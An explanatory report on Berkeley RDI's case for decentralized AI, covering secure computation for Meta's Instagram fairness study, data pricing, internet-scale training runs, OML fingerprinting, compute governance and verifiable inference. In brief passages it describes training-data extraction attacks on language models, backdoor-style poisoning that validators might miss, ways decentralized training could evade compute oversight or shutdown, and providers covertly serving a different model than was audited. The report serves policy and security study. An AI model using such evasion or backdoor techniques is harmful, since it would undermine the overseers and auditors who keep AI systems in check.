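# Berkeley RDI's case for decentralized AI and its bearing on AI safety

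## The founding argument and its use for personal data, 2021–2022

The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI), at the University of California, Berkeley, studies artificial intelligence together with decentralization, which means building a system so that no single party can control it and its users need not trust any single party for it to work. Its co-directors are Dawn Song, a computer scientist with a long record in computer security, and Christine Parlour, a finance scholar. In its conference slides, *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI* (2025), the center reports 18 faculty members and describes its mission as advancing "the science and technology of decentralization and decentralized intelligence" and making it accessible to everyone. An event listing, ETHSF's *&lt;d/acc day&gt; @ UC Berkeley* (2025), dates the center's work to fall 2021.

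Much of RDI's early work concerned blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in agreement with no central operator, and the center drew support from that industry. In February 2022 the Algorand Foundation (2022), which promotes the Algorand blockchain, announced a partnership to support RDI's courses on blockchains and the financial services that run on them. Song also had a commercial interest in the case she was making for decentralization. She founded Oasis Labs, a data-privacy startup that had raised more than $45 million by late 2022, and her best practical evidence in those years came from that company.

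### Three words and a security claim

Song explained the center's name in a December podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Responsible Decentralized Intelligence* (2022). She used "responsible" to cover privacy, compliance with regulation, fairness, ethics, inclusiveness and a level playing field for innovators, and did not rank them. "Decentralized" meant that a system works without central trust. "Intelligence" meant making good decisions, as individuals and as a society, increasingly through software agents that decide on people's behalf. She hoped that individual users would control these agents and that the agents would serve those users' interests, so that the largest technology companies would not hold all the intelligence. RDI returned to that hope in its agent projects of 2025 and 2026.

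The underlying argument is about security. Song told SuperDataScience that avoiding central trust is "the most secure way of building secure systems", because such a system maintains its guarantees even after an attacker has taken over some of the parties running it. This depends on threshold trust, the assumption that the number of parties an attacker can compromise stays below a set limit.

Some invented numbers show how much the assumption buys. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one operator. A system with a single operator then fails 10% of the time. Now let five operators run it, with the break-ins independent of one another, and let the attacker need three of them. The chance of success is

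$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.0086,$$

or about 0.9%, a nearly twelvefold improvement. But operators often run the same software on the same kind of chip. If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that exposes all five at once, the attacker's chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, about 5.8%, and most of the gain is gone. At a little over 9% the five are no safer than the one. The quality of the operators matters too: five careless ones, each with a 30% chance of falling, lose three or more of their number about 16% of the time, which is worse than one careful company. So Song's claim holds for operators who are competent and who fail for different reasons. It is too strong as a general rule.

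These figures give the odds that the system runs as specified, but they do not measure whether it is a good system. AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, accident or systems that pursue unintended goals. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with whether a system pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Threshold trust helps with safety where the danger is a thief, a saboteur or a corrupt insider. It does not change the goals a model acquired in training, so five honest, uncompromised operators will faithfully run a model with a harmful goal.

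### The responsible data economy

Song first applied the idea to personal data. In *Taking Responsibility for Data*, an essay about hopes for 2020, she complained that people had almost no control over the data they generate, while hospitals and researchers could not pool data that would do good. She called the alternative a responsible data economy. In *Towards Building a Responsible Data Economy*, Song (2021) presented its three principles to a conference of software developers: establish and enforce people's rights over data, distribute the value created from data fairly, and use data efficiently for the welfare of society.

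Song conceded that the usefulness of data is naturally in tension with privacy, and argued that the usual remedies handle this badly. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but someone has to decrypt it to use it. Removing names often fails too. She cited "anonymized" phone location data that the New York Times used to follow a Secret Service agent through a day with President Trump, from Mar-a-Lago to a golf club and back.

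She wanted technology that lets others use data without copying it. One such method is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. Each device keeps its data and sends only updates to the model to a central server. In a fully decentralized version, the devices exchange updates directly, without a server.

### The Instagram fairness assessment

Song's main example of these methods in use was Oasis Labs' project with Meta, the owner of Instagram. Meta wanted to know whether its algorithms, such as those that rank posts, served people of different races equally well. This required knowing people's race, but Meta had reasons not to ask them directly. Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022) pointed to the company's troubled record, including allegations of digital redlining, the practice of excluding minority groups from housing and other opportunities online.

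Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) describes the procedure. A notice in Instagram invited people in the United States to answer one voluntary question about their race or ethnicity. Those who clicked were sent to YouGov, an outside survey company, each with a new random number. YouGov saw the answers and the numbers but not the Instagram accounts, while Meta could match numbers to accounts but did not see the answers. YouGov then split each answer into shares and distributed them among several institutions. A July 2022 update to *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) names four: Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and Oasis Labs itself. YouGov was to delete the raw answers within 30 days.

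The splitting is a form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. For example, suppose three people answer yes (1), no (0) and yes (1), and three institutions hold the shares. All sums are modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 101 is kept. For each person, the survey company draws two random numbers between 0 and 100 as the first two shares, then picks the third so that all three add up to the answer.

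| | Holder A | Holder B | Holder C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (yes) | 37 | 82 | 84 | 1 |
| Person 2 (no) | 15 | 60 | 26 | 0 |
| Person 3 (yes) | 90 | 44 | 69 | 1 |
| Holder's total | 41 | 85 | 78 | 2 |

Each holder adds up its own column and announces only the total. The totals 41, 85 and 78 make 204, which leaves 2, so two people said yes. Holder A has seen only random numbers. Even if A and B combine their shares for person 1, they learn nothing about that person's answer, because a third share of 84 would mean yes, a third share of 83 would mean no, and both are equally likely.

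Besides counting the people in each group, Meta wanted to add up a model's scores for them. If the three people's scores are 3, 5 and 4, the total for the two who said yes should be 3 + 4, or 7. Each holder multiplies each person's share by that person's score and adds the results. A gets 546, which leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 101; B gets 722, which leaves 15; and C gets 658, which leaves 52. The three remainders add up to 108, which leaves 7. Dividing this total by the number of people in the group gives an average that Meta can compare with another group's.

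Meta did not want to show the institutions its scores either, so it encrypted them. The multiplication is still possible with homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute the encrypted form of x + y from the encrypted forms of x and y without the key. Multiplying by a known whole number is repeated addition. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to arbitrary computation, so a single server could do all the work without anyone having to trust it. Song said it still required a great deal of computation on large amounts of data, so the project combined a less computationally demanding mixture of methods with a trust assumption about the institutions.

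Before returning the encrypted total, the institutions added random noise to it. An exact total can betray a person: Meta could enter a score of 1 for one user and 0 for everybody else, and the sum would be that user's answer. The noise serves to guarantee differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. A randomized procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

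$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With ε = 0.1, one person's participation can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 5, it can make a result up to 148 times as likely, which is little protection. The project also used zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a hidden number lies in an allowed range. Without such a check, a party could enter a score of a million for one person, and the noise would be too small to hide it.

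Meta states that only all the shares together reveal an answer. With four holders and the 10% figure used above, an attacker who needs all four succeeds once in 10,000 tries. But the loss of any one holder stops the computation, and at 10% each that happens 34% of the time. The independence of the holders is also open to doubt. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* describes the company as having designed and built the system with Meta. Oasis Labs also held shares, so an error in its code could have exposed several holders at once, making an attack more likely to succeed than this calculation suggests. And for the weeks until YouGov deleted the raw answers, YouGov and Meta together had everything needed to match answers to accounts, so privacy still depended on trusting the two companies to keep their records apart.

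Control over the results stayed centralized with Meta, which chose the questions, subject to its own internal review, and which alone could decrypt the totals. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed the plan in *Meta’s Racial Identification Data Survey Holds Promise* (2022). Six months later, Meta (2023) described the project in a progress report on fairness but did not say whether it had found Instagram to be fair. Its launch announcement had given neither a value for ε nor a target number of respondents. The design kept individual users' data from Meta but gave users no way to learn or check what Meta found.

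Privacy technology can hinder such checks. Meta runs a separate system that evens out which groups see housing ads, under a legal settlement that requires an outside reviewer. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta had not disclosed its ε even to that reviewer, and that the noise added for privacy made Meta's reported numbers harder to verify.

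Instagram (2022) invited a random selection of users, but those who accepted may differ from those who ignored the invitation, and cryptography can't correct for that. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report the same problem at LinkedIn in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. About 6% of its American members had volunteered their race or ethnicity, and this group was too small and self-selected to represent the rest. LinkedIn therefore combines the volunteers' answers with estimates from surnames and places of residence. It also adds noise to every volunteered answer before any computation starts, which protects people better but makes the results less accurate. With six categories, a record keeps its true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), which is only 35% at ε = 1. LinkedIn uses the system regularly, so the Instagram project's general approach has proved practical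 at large scale.

### Leaks from finished models, and tools on the shelf

Secret sharing protects data during a computation, but Song's research had shown that a trained model, which is the output of a computation, can leak the data it was trained on. She and her co-authors trained a small language model on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the bankrupt energy company that contains real social security and credit card numbers. They then tried to extract these secrets using only queries to the model. According to Song's 2021 slides, the attack recovered 3 of 10 secrets completely.

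Later work found the same problem in larger models. Song and others tested GPT-2, a much larger language model from OpenAI, because both the model and its training data were public. They had it generate 200,000 pieces of text, used 18 variants of the attack to pick out 1,800 likely cases of memorization, and checked them against the internet and the training data. They extracted training data this way. By late 2022, her group was also examining image generators, and Meta was simulating attacks on one of its own vision models. Song proposed training models with differential privacy as a remedy. In her group's tests, the attack recovered no secrets from a model trained that way.

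Few organizations used these tools, even though they worked. Song told SuperDataScience that most of the ideas in hundreds of papers had been "just sitting on the bookshelf". Google and Apple used differential privacy, but only for special purposes. One reason was speed. According to figures from 2020 and 2021 in her slides, classifying one image by secure two-party computation took about 550 seconds, compared with 0.003 seconds on an ordinary graphics chip, and training a mid-sized image model among three parties would take more than seven years. The slow speed also explains why the Instagram project computed only sums.

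The other obstacles were a lack of expertise and difficult engineering. Each kind of statistic needs its own differentially private version, and few analysts know how to build one. In the Meta project, most of the time went into getting separate institutions to run a working system together, and a small part went into designing the algorithm. Meta, answering a government inquiry in *Request for Information (RFI) on Advancing Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2022), also cited low awareness and unclear law. It admitted that these methods can make results less accurate for small minorities, which is a problem when the methods are used to measure fairness to those groups.

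Song's answer was to package the tools. PrivateSQL, an Oasis Labs product, sits between an analyst and a database and rewrites each query so that the result satisfies differential privacy. The analyst needs no special knowledge, and the database does not have to change. The idea grew out of work with Uber, which had fired employees for looking up customers' rides but still wanted its staff to learn from ride data. CoLink, developed at RDI, provides ready-made components for computations that several institutions run jointly. Song, one of its developers, estimated that it would have cut many months of engineering on the Meta project to a week or two.

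### Owning data and being paid for it

Privacy covers only part of the first principle. The second principle, fair distribution of value, is more contentious. Soon after founding Oasis Labs, Song told the New York Times that the world could be very different if users were to keep control of their data "and get revenue from it", according to IAPP's *Professor envisions data privacy online*.

Personal data is hard to price because one person's record is worth almost nothing to a model that has millions of others. Song's group proposed using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns together. Each person receives the average of what their data adds, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose two sisters, Ana and Bea, have genetic data that give a model the same information, and Carl is unrelated to them. Whichever sister joins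 first adds $6 of value, the other adds nothing, and Carl always adds $4. Carl receives $4, and each sister receives $3 because she joins before the other in half of the possible orders.

The rule is fair in a precise sense, but an exact calculation needs the value of the model for every possible subset of contributors, which is 8 subsets for three people and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. In 2019, Song and her colleagues published faster methods that make the calculation feasible. These methods do not establish who decides what counts as value, and in practice that is likely to be the buyer.

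The example of the sisters also shows why data is a poor fit for the idea of property. If Bea declines to sell, Ana's payment doubles, although Ana's data hasn't changed. If Bea sells and Ana declines, the buyer still learns a good deal about Ana, without her agreement and without paying her. Song acknowledged this difficulty in 2021, and also that a buyer who has copied data cannot give it back. Secure computation is a fair answer to the copying problem, since the buyer never holds the raw data, but it doesn't protect Ana, because what the buyer legitimately learns from Bea's data also reveals information about her. Speakers on a panel recorded in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* raised a different objection, that talk of ownership loses sight of human dignity, which implies that some uses of data are wrong whatever the payment.

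The most promising replies have a collective body handle people's data, rather than leaving each person to sell their own. Song's slides mention Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's proposal to treat data as labor, with unions that bargain for everyone who supplies it. She also predicted that data trusts, which manage many people's data for their benefit, would become predominant within ten years. A union or trust could set terms for both sisters at once and would have some bargaining power against a large buyer, but its members would have to trust it as a central party. RadicalxChange's *A Letter on Data Governance and Democracy* therefore asks for intermediaries that are independent and democratically accountable. Institutions and law have to supply those safeguards.

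## Decentralized AI models and the dispute over control, from 2023

In 2023 RDI began to apply its argument to AI models as well as to the data behind them, mainly by holding events. RDI reports that more than 1,000 people attended its first summit on decentralization and AI, in Berkeley in August 2023, and more than 500 attended the second, in New York a year later. The third was held in Berkeley on August 3, 2025.

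The 2024 program, Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Responsible Decentralized Intelligence 2024*, set out a goal: a complete open-source system for building AI, decentralized throughout. It had four parts:

- infrastructure for training models and for running them, with ways to check a model's origin and integrity
- open data, models and tools
- personal AI that keeps its user's data private and deserves the user's trust
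- a democratic, decentralized process for AI governance and alignment

Song gave a keynote on "responsible, democratized AI for all". Founders of decentralized-AI companies and investors in the field filled much of the afternoon. The only talk with "safety" in its title came from MLCommons, an industry consortium building a shared safety benchmark. On the fourth part, Tanusree Sharma presented a platform for people to decide democratically what values an AI model should follow. Such a vote can settle what developers should aim for, but they still have to find a training method that achieves it.

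### Training over the internet

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. In a data center, each group of chips processes its own batch of text, calculates how the parameters should change, and shares the result before any group starts its next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips exchanging updates several times a second.

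Home internet connections are far too slow to share every training step. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, one full exchange is 20 GB. Over 1,000 steps, a contributor who shares every step sends 20 TB, while one who shares every 500th step sends 40 GB. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the first upload takes about a month and the second about an hour and a half.

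Most decentralized training therefore proceeds in rounds, as federated learning does:

1. Every contributor starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains that copy on a different share of the text for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each works out how far its parameters have moved and sends only the difference.
4. The contributors average the differences, apply the average to the shared model and start again.

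If a parameter starts at 5.0 and three contributors end up with 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, its new shared value is 4.7. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes the result somewhat worse than that of ordinary training. The loss in quality is small even with 500 steps between exchanges, but it grows with the number of contributors. Going from one contributor to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 contributors would need about six times as much computation as a data center to reach the same quality.

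Large companies use similar methods to spread a training run over several of their own sites, because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this distributed training. They reserve "decentralized" for runs in which a community supplies the computers and no central party coordinates them, and they found that no project had fully met this definition.

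### How large the runs have become

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the internet up to March 2026. It produced a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps. To compress the updates, they sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position instead of the usual 32 bits per number. This made each update about 146 times smaller (64 × 32/14). They carried over most of what they left out to the next round. Twenty minutes of training then needed only 70 seconds of communication.

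Anyone with the hardware could join without approval, so the project needed protection against useless or hostile updates. A program called a validator measured whether an update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. To detect contributors who copied someone else's work, it also checked that the update helped more on the text assigned to that contributor than on other text. The system accepted at most 20 contributors per round and scaled their updates so that none could dominate. Because these checks reward better prediction, they might well miss an update that improves prediction on average but also trains the model to respond harmfully to some rare phrase.

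On MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

Each Covenant contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips. Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026) comes closer to the popular picture of people pooling their home computers. Its 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a model called Pluralis-8B in 40 days, at 63% of a data center's efficiency. Agora cuts the model into pieces and gives each contributor one, so a small machine can help train a large model.

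Openness doesn't require any of this. In September 2026, Open Athena announced a much larger training run on donated computing power, with code, experiments and training logs open to the public (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralized model from the startup Prime Intellect. The last column uses a standard estimate of six operations per token for each parameter in use.

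| Run | Who supplied the computers | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | up to 14 approved nodes | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors, open to anyone | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | up to 20 at a time, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Marin (planned) | one project, with a donor's chips | 535 billion, 23 billion in use per token | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

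In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B is in the same range, and the leading models have since advanced. The computation used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and at those rates decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10²⁷, enough for a frontier model in 2025. Prime Intellect had hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but it trained its next large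 model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

Pooling computers does not by itself spread control, either. Covenant-72B relied on the validator to choose whose work counted, on storage from a single company, Cloudflare, and on the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate contributors. A month after publishing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Covenant AI's allegation that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, still held authority over the network and had taken punitive action against Covenant AI. If the allegation is true, one person can still control a network of thousands of independent machines.

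### Open, monetizable and loyal models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can charge for it and refuse harmful requests, but users must hand over their data and accept whatever changes the company makes. If the company publishes the weights instead, it loses the income and the control. At the 2024 summit, Pramod Viswanath, a Princeton professor and a core contributor to Sentient, presented a proposed solution called OML, for "open, monetizable and loyal".

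*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), which Viswanath co-wrote, defines how it should work. The user downloads the model and runs it locally. For each input x, the user sends the owner h(x), a code tied to that input, which can be a cryptographic commitment that hides the input. If the owner approves, the user gets back a token, valid only for that input, that lets the model answer normally. Without the token, the answers are poor. Hiding the input protects privacy, but it also weakens the owner's ability to prevent misuse, because the owner can turn away a customer but has no direct way to recognize a dangerous question.

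A user who has the whole file can find a simple check and delete it, so the check has to be hard to separate from the computation that produces good answers. Cheng and colleagues consider several ways to do this. Scrambling the software adds little computation but has no proven security. Running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, requires trusting the chip's maker. Fully homomorphic encryption has strong guarantees but makes the computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. The researchers also prove that no version is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers, because such an attacker can reconstruct what the model does from enough answers.

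The version they have built, OML 1.0, catches violations afterwards. Its developers train the model to give secret replies to secret prompts, known as fingerprints. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to report every use. Inspectors then pose as customers and send the secret prompts. If the secret reply comes back and the host has not reported that use, it loses money. When a host hides a share α of its uses, n independent probes catch it with probability

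$$1-(1-\alpha)^n.$$

A host that hides one use in ten has about a 96% chance of being caught within 30 probes. In tests on a model of about 7 billion parameters, the developers could add roughly 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, at least half survived further training.

OML 1.0 is therefore a plausible way to collect payment from businesses. It does little about the users who worry safety researchers most, since no inspector will ever check someone who runs the model in private without a deposit. "Loyal" here also means loyal to the owner, while Song wants AI that is loyal to its user. Even the ideal version would decentralize only the running of the model, and the owner could still refuse permission to use it.

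### Fear of a few, fear of everyone

Supporters of decentralized AI begin their argument with the concentration of computing power. Toth and Oprisa (2026) write in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, a company paper on a method tested only at small scale, that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." Critics fear that decentralization could lead to a dangerous model that nobody can detect, restrict or stop.

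Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, takes both fears seriously. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at 8% or 9%. He also warned that giving all the power to one organization for safety's sake could create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape". He instead proposes d/acc, usually spelled out as decentralized, defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves and avoiding those that concentrate power.

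Buterin also raised a problem with relying on many competing AIs to keep one another in check. If every project grows in proportion to its size, a project that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. But AI that helps to improve AI may grow faster than that. Suppose growth is proportional to the square of size, and two projects start at 1.1 and 1.0. By the time the smaller project has grown tenfold, the larger is 11 times the size of the smaller. A balance among many projects wouldn't last under those conditions, even if they began nearly equal.

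RDI co-hosted a d/acc day at Berkeley on March 13, 2025. Much of the morning agenda, listed in Berkeley RDI's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley*, covered clean indoor air, detection of airborne germs, and vaccines. Later talks covered verifiable chips and online tools for gauging public opinion at scale. Song and Buterin then discussed responsible, decentralized AI on a panel. Juan Benet joined them, according to *Building Responsible Decentralized AI*, an attendee's account from Sandbox Labs AI.

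Benet, who has a background in open source and founded Protocol Labs, a company known for decentralized data storage, granted that open development spreads power and reduces the first mover's advantage. For extremely advanced AI, however, he had "been mostly on the other side", because attackers would get the same models and the risks extended to extinction. He thought closed development was dangerous too, because small groups could exploit their lead and nations could race each other. Buterin preferred tools that people work with closely over independent artificial agents. Song expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, and wanted to use it to write software together with a proof that the software is secure.

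So the panel did not split into supporters and opponents of decentralization. Benet's view carries particular weight because it runs against his background. But it concerns AI far more advanced than anything decentralized networks have trained, and it is compatible with supporting a project like Pluralis-8B.

### What governments could still see and stop

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons why computing power suits this purpose. Large training runs use noticeable amounts of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and governments can count the operations used in training as a rough measure of what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic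 risk and places extra duties on its developer.

Kryś and colleagues see decentralized training as a threat to this approach. Powerful models would spread to more people. Developers could divide a run among several providers so that no single one sees its full size, and the customer checks and monitoring that might reveal this are developing too slowly. Shutting a model down would also become harder. An openly released model still needs specialized data centers to serve many users, which gives authorities a place to intervene, but a true peer-to-peer network might have no such place. (The same worry returns with AI agents that nobody can stop.)

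They also list benefits of decentralization. Community-owned models could offset the power of a few companies, and people might contribute private data through methods such as federated learning. They do not think chips will matter less, because training with less communication takes just as much computation. The owners of the most chips therefore keep their lead, and export controls remain effective. They take no position on whether decentralization is good overall.

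Covenant-72B would not have been hard to find, because it left records on a public blockchain, stored its updates with one company, and depended on people who owned scarce chips. The critics' fear applies to a secret run without these weak points. The thousandfold gap in computing power between decentralized and frontier training runs offers some reassurance, but the European legal threshold is much lower than the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the threshold amount, and at the recent pace of growth, a decentralized run would cross the threshold in 2027.

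Better technical checks will probably not be ready by then. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for international treaties, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. Estimates suggest that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

### Positions in between

In June 2026, Berkeley computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez rejected both camps in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*. They agree with the safety camp that nobody can enforce safeguards on a powerful model after its weights are public, and with the other camp that companies can use safety as an argument for rules that shut out competitors. They also argue that open models alone won't settle the dispute, because weak models are safe but leave power where it is, and models strong enough to shift power are dangerous.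 Decentralized training currently produces only the weaker kind.

Asawa and Gonzalez propose spreading knowledge more widely than weights. They want new nonprofit institutions with enough money and computing power to work at the frontier, train independent experts and advise governments. Trusted researchers could examine the inside of a company's model under secure conditions, and the company would no longer choose them. They compare this to medicine, where the firm that develops a drug does not approve it alone. This seems the most practical of the middle positions, but it depends on permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists, some of whom have interests of their own. Asawa and Gonzalez admit that today's leading AI companies began with similar ideals and changed because they needed money.

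Ben Goertzel, who leads the decentralized-AI project SingularityNET, offers a technical answer in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. He considers central control much more dangerous than decentralization, but concedes that somebody could copy part of an open network and train the copy toward harmful goals. He proposes to split the component that chooses each next step of reasoning into secret shares held by many computers. Enough of them would have to cooperate at every important step, and there would be no complete copy to steal. This applies threshold trust to a model's abilities, and it would also let the operators refuse a dangerous task together. The proposal is a first sketch, and Goertzel writes that decentralization doesn't "fully solve anything" in itself. He acknowledges that an attacker could train an imitation by watching the network's outputs, and that an authorized group could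 still ask for something harmful.

Song's position draws on both sides. In 2023 she signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That separates her from those who dismiss such warnings as fearmongering. At the 2025 panel she objected to AI that companies train to maximize their revenue, and she called for "science and evidence-based AI policy" because AI researchers disagree about the basic risks.

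Testing has to happen before release because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a government can lift a restriction that proves needless. Kryś and colleagues recommend assessing marginal risk, meaning how much harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. By that standard Covenant-72B looks acceptable, since it performs about as well as a model that anyone could download in 2023. A decentralized model near the frontier would need a new assessment, and its contributors would have to agree in advance on who could cancel the release.

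## Cryptographic proof of what a model computed, 2024–2026

Testing a model before release protects the public only if the company then deploys the model that passed. Users cannot check this, because the text a hosted model returns does not show which model wrote it. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *zkGPT* that a provider can cut its costs by quietly running a smaller model. Liang Song (2026), an independent researcher and not RDI's Dawn Song, lists subtler ways to save money in *FlashProve-Next*, such as storing the weights less precisely, cutting the context short or allowing less hidden reasoning. Auditors cannot be sure which model users get either, since a company can submit one model for testing and serve another.

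Verifiable computation methods let others check that a stated program produced a stated output, usually without running it again. RDI's 2024 summit included talks on verifiable AI. Dawn Song had worked on the mathematics before RDI existed, co-writing Libra, a 2019 proof system. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), Libra made the work of producing a proof grow only in proportion to the size of the computation, and kept secret inputs hidden.

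### From the weights to a proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a model with a certain published fingerprint turns this prompt into this reply. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks, which fit together as follows:

1. The company commits to the weights. One way is to hash them in blocks, hash the hashes in pairs, and carry on until one short fingerprint remains, which the company publishes. It cannot change a weight afterwards without changing the fingerprint.
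2. The company writes the computation as equations between whole numbers. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model, becomes sums of products. Functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic go into a table of allowed input and output pairs, and the company has to show that every pair it used is in the table.
3. The company runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about them. In a method called sumcheck, 30 short rounds reduce a claim about a sum of 2³⁰ terms to a claim about one value. If the first claim was false, the last one almost certainly is too.
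4. The user or auditor checks the answers against the prompt, the reply and the published fingerprint, without ever seeing the weights.

The equations hold modulo a prime, as the sums did in the Instagram project's secure multiparty computation. Modulo 101, 3 and 104 are the same, so a company could cheat by substituting one for the other. To prevent this, Solberg's system uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and sets bounds for every equation, so that neither side of an equation can get large enough to wrap around.

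### Why checking can cost less than computing

Freivalds' test, a method from the 1970s for checking a matrix product, shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a company claims that AB = C, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are equal for every r. Suppose the company changes the 8 in C to a 9. With r = (0, 1), Br is (0, 2) and A(Br) is (4, 8), but the altered C gives (4, 9), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both equal (4, 10), and the test misses the error because r multiplies the second column of C by zero.

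At least half of all such vectors reveal any given error, so the chance that 20 independent ones all fail to reveal it is below one in a million. Checking with one vector takes three matrix-vector products. For matrices this small, that means 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute AB directly. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, checking with 20 vectors takes about a billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing the product directly.

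The company must not know r before it fixes C. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. Proof systems therefore make the company commit first and then derive the challenges from a hash of what it committed to.

On its own, Freivalds' test requires the checker to see A, B and C in full, and B might be the company's weights. Zero-knowledge systems also use a random check, but apply it to committed values. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, a 2025 paper on a system called ZK-DeepSeek, gives a construction for multiplying an a × n matrix by an n × b matrix. The number of equations in it grows with a × n + n × b, although the multiplication itself takes a × n × b steps.

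### Proofs, protected chips and referees

A trusted execution environment avoids most of the extra computation a proof requires. The chip signs a certificate, or attestation, of the code loaded into its protected area. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) explains that the client compares this certificate with the published fingerprints of the source code before sending an encrypted prompt that only the code in the protected area can read.

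The other main alternative is to rerun the computation if somebody disputes it. Several providers run the same model. If two disagree, a referee compares their intermediate results and repeatedly halves the stretch in which they diverge until a single step is left. The referee then runs only that step. About 20 halvings are enough for a million steps. This method requires the machines to produce identical results. Ordinary AI software does not guarantee that, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.

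| | What users must trust | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | the cryptography and the checking software | tens to thousands of times the original computation | hides the weights from users, but the provider still reads the prompt |
| Trusted execution environment | the chip maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attack | close to an ordinary run | can hide the prompt from the provider and the weights from users |
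| Re-execution on dispute | at least one honest party among those running the model | at least one extra run | everyone who reruns the model needs the weights and the prompt |

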